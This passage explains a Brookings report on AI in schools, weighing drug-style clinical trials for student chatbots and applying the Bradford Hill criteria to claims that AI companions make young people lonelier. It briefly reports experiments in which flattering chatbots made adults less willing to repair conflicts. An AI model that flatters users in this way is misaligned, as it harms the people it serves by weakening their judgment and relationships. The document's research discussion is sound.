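Recommendation 4 covers research on AI's benefits and risks, on teachers, and on schools in poor countries. Brookings wants some results quickly, for the same reason it ran a premortem. It also wants studies that continue after a project's funding ends, which would help show whether thinking skills develop normally over several years.

The report's boldest idea, from a member of the Delphi panel, is that governments consider whether AI used by nearly all students should go through a series of clinical trials, as medicines do. The trials would produce an analysis of risks and benefits, and public labels would warn of proven harms. Researchers would then keep monitoring the products and could recommend limits for certain ages or for students with particular conditions.

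A new drug usually goes through three phases of trials before sale. Researchers first give it to a small group to look for dangerous effects, then to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work, and finally to a much larger group in a randomized comparison. Researchers testing a homework chatbot might watch 30 students use it, try it in a few schools, and then randomly assign 100 schools to use it or carry on as before. At the end of the year, all the students would take an exam without AI and answer questions about their friendships.

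The comparison with drugs works well in some respects. Doctors prescribe many medicines without fully understanding how they work, so a regulator wouldn't need a complete theory of how chatbots affect children. A trial also measures benefits and harms in the same students, so nobody would have to weigh an anecdote about harm against a test score from somewhere else. That would answer much of Penuel's objection to the Brookings verdict. A label could include specific findings, for example that students who used the chatbot for homework did worse on later exams.

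The comparison with drug trials fails most clearly when the product changes. A pill stays the same throughout a trial, but a company may update a chatbot every month. Students in a ten-month trial would then use about ten versions, and the company would already be selling another by the time schools read the results. When the Turkish experiment was published, schools could already buy much better models than the one it tested.

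That experiment is still useful because it tested holding back answers, a feature companies can build into any model. Regulators could also test features instead of versions. They could also require the company to keep one approved version unchanged for a school year, except for urgent safety fixes, and repeat a short test before replacing it. Students would have an older version for up to a year, which is a small drawback if that version is known to be safe.

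Other differences are harder to deal with. Regulators approve a drug for a particular illness, but a student may use the same chatbot to learn fractions and to talk about a breakup. An hour of chatting can also mean very different things, whereas a dose of 20 milligrams is the same for everyone. Researchers can't give the comparison group a convincing fake chatbot, and those students may use a real one at home. Drugs rarely affect people who don't take them, but some students' use of AI can make a teacher distrust the whole class.

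Drugs must pass their trials before companies can sell them. Brookings proposes to study products that nearly all students already use, which is closer to monitoring a drug after approval. A government that wanted the full protection of the drug system would have to keep new chatbots away from children until the trials ended. This might be reasonable for a companion mode, which offers little educational benefit, but delaying a mathematics tutor for several years could deprive students of real learning.

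### Judging causes without a trial

When a trial would be unethical, Brookings recommends the Bradford Hill criteria, nine considerations that the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965 for judging whether a link between two things is causal. For example, researchers who suspect that AI companions make lonely children lonelier can't ethically assign lonely 12-year-olds to use one for a year. Hill had helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer, which researchers couldn't ethically test by assigning people to smoke.

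The table applies the criteria to the claim that AI companions make young people lonelier, using evidence from the 16-country survey and the experiments on flattering chatbots.

| Criterion | Question about companions | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Are users much lonelier than nonusers? | Users who treat AI as a friend report more loneliness, but not necessarily much more |
| Consistency | Do different studies find the same link? | One large survey does; others should repeat it |
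| Specificity | Is loneliness tied to this cause in particular? | No, it has many causes |
| Temporality | Did companion use come first? | Unknown, because the survey was taken at one time |
| Gradient | Does more use go with more loneliness? | Not established |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Yes, a companion can take up time and make real friends seem difficult |
| Coherence | Does the claim fit what else is known? | Partly, since most companion users also have a close friend |
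| Experiment | Does changing the exposure change the result? | Flattery made adults less willing to repair a conflict, but this isn't loneliness |
| Analogy | Has something similar caused such harm? | Perhaps social media, though researchers dispute its effects |

Hill said that none of the nine could provide indisputable evidence on its own, and only temporality is strictly necessary, since a cause can't come after its effect, so they shouldn't be added up like points. The case against smoking was also unusually strong. Smokers died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of nonsmokers, and another difference between the groups that could explain so large a gap is hard to think of. If companion users turn out to be only slightly lonelier than nonusers, other differences between the two groups could easily explain it.

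Funders could start with research on whether students are lonely before they use AI companions or become lonely afterward, which the existing evidence doesn't show. Researchers could survey several thousand students who don't yet use a companion and repeat the survey every few months. If the lonelier students were more likely to start, loneliness would explain at least part of the link. If students who started then became lonelier than students who had been equally lonely but didn't start, the case against companions would be much stronger. Researchers could also pay a random half of existing users to stop for a month, which would be far easier to justify than asking children to start.
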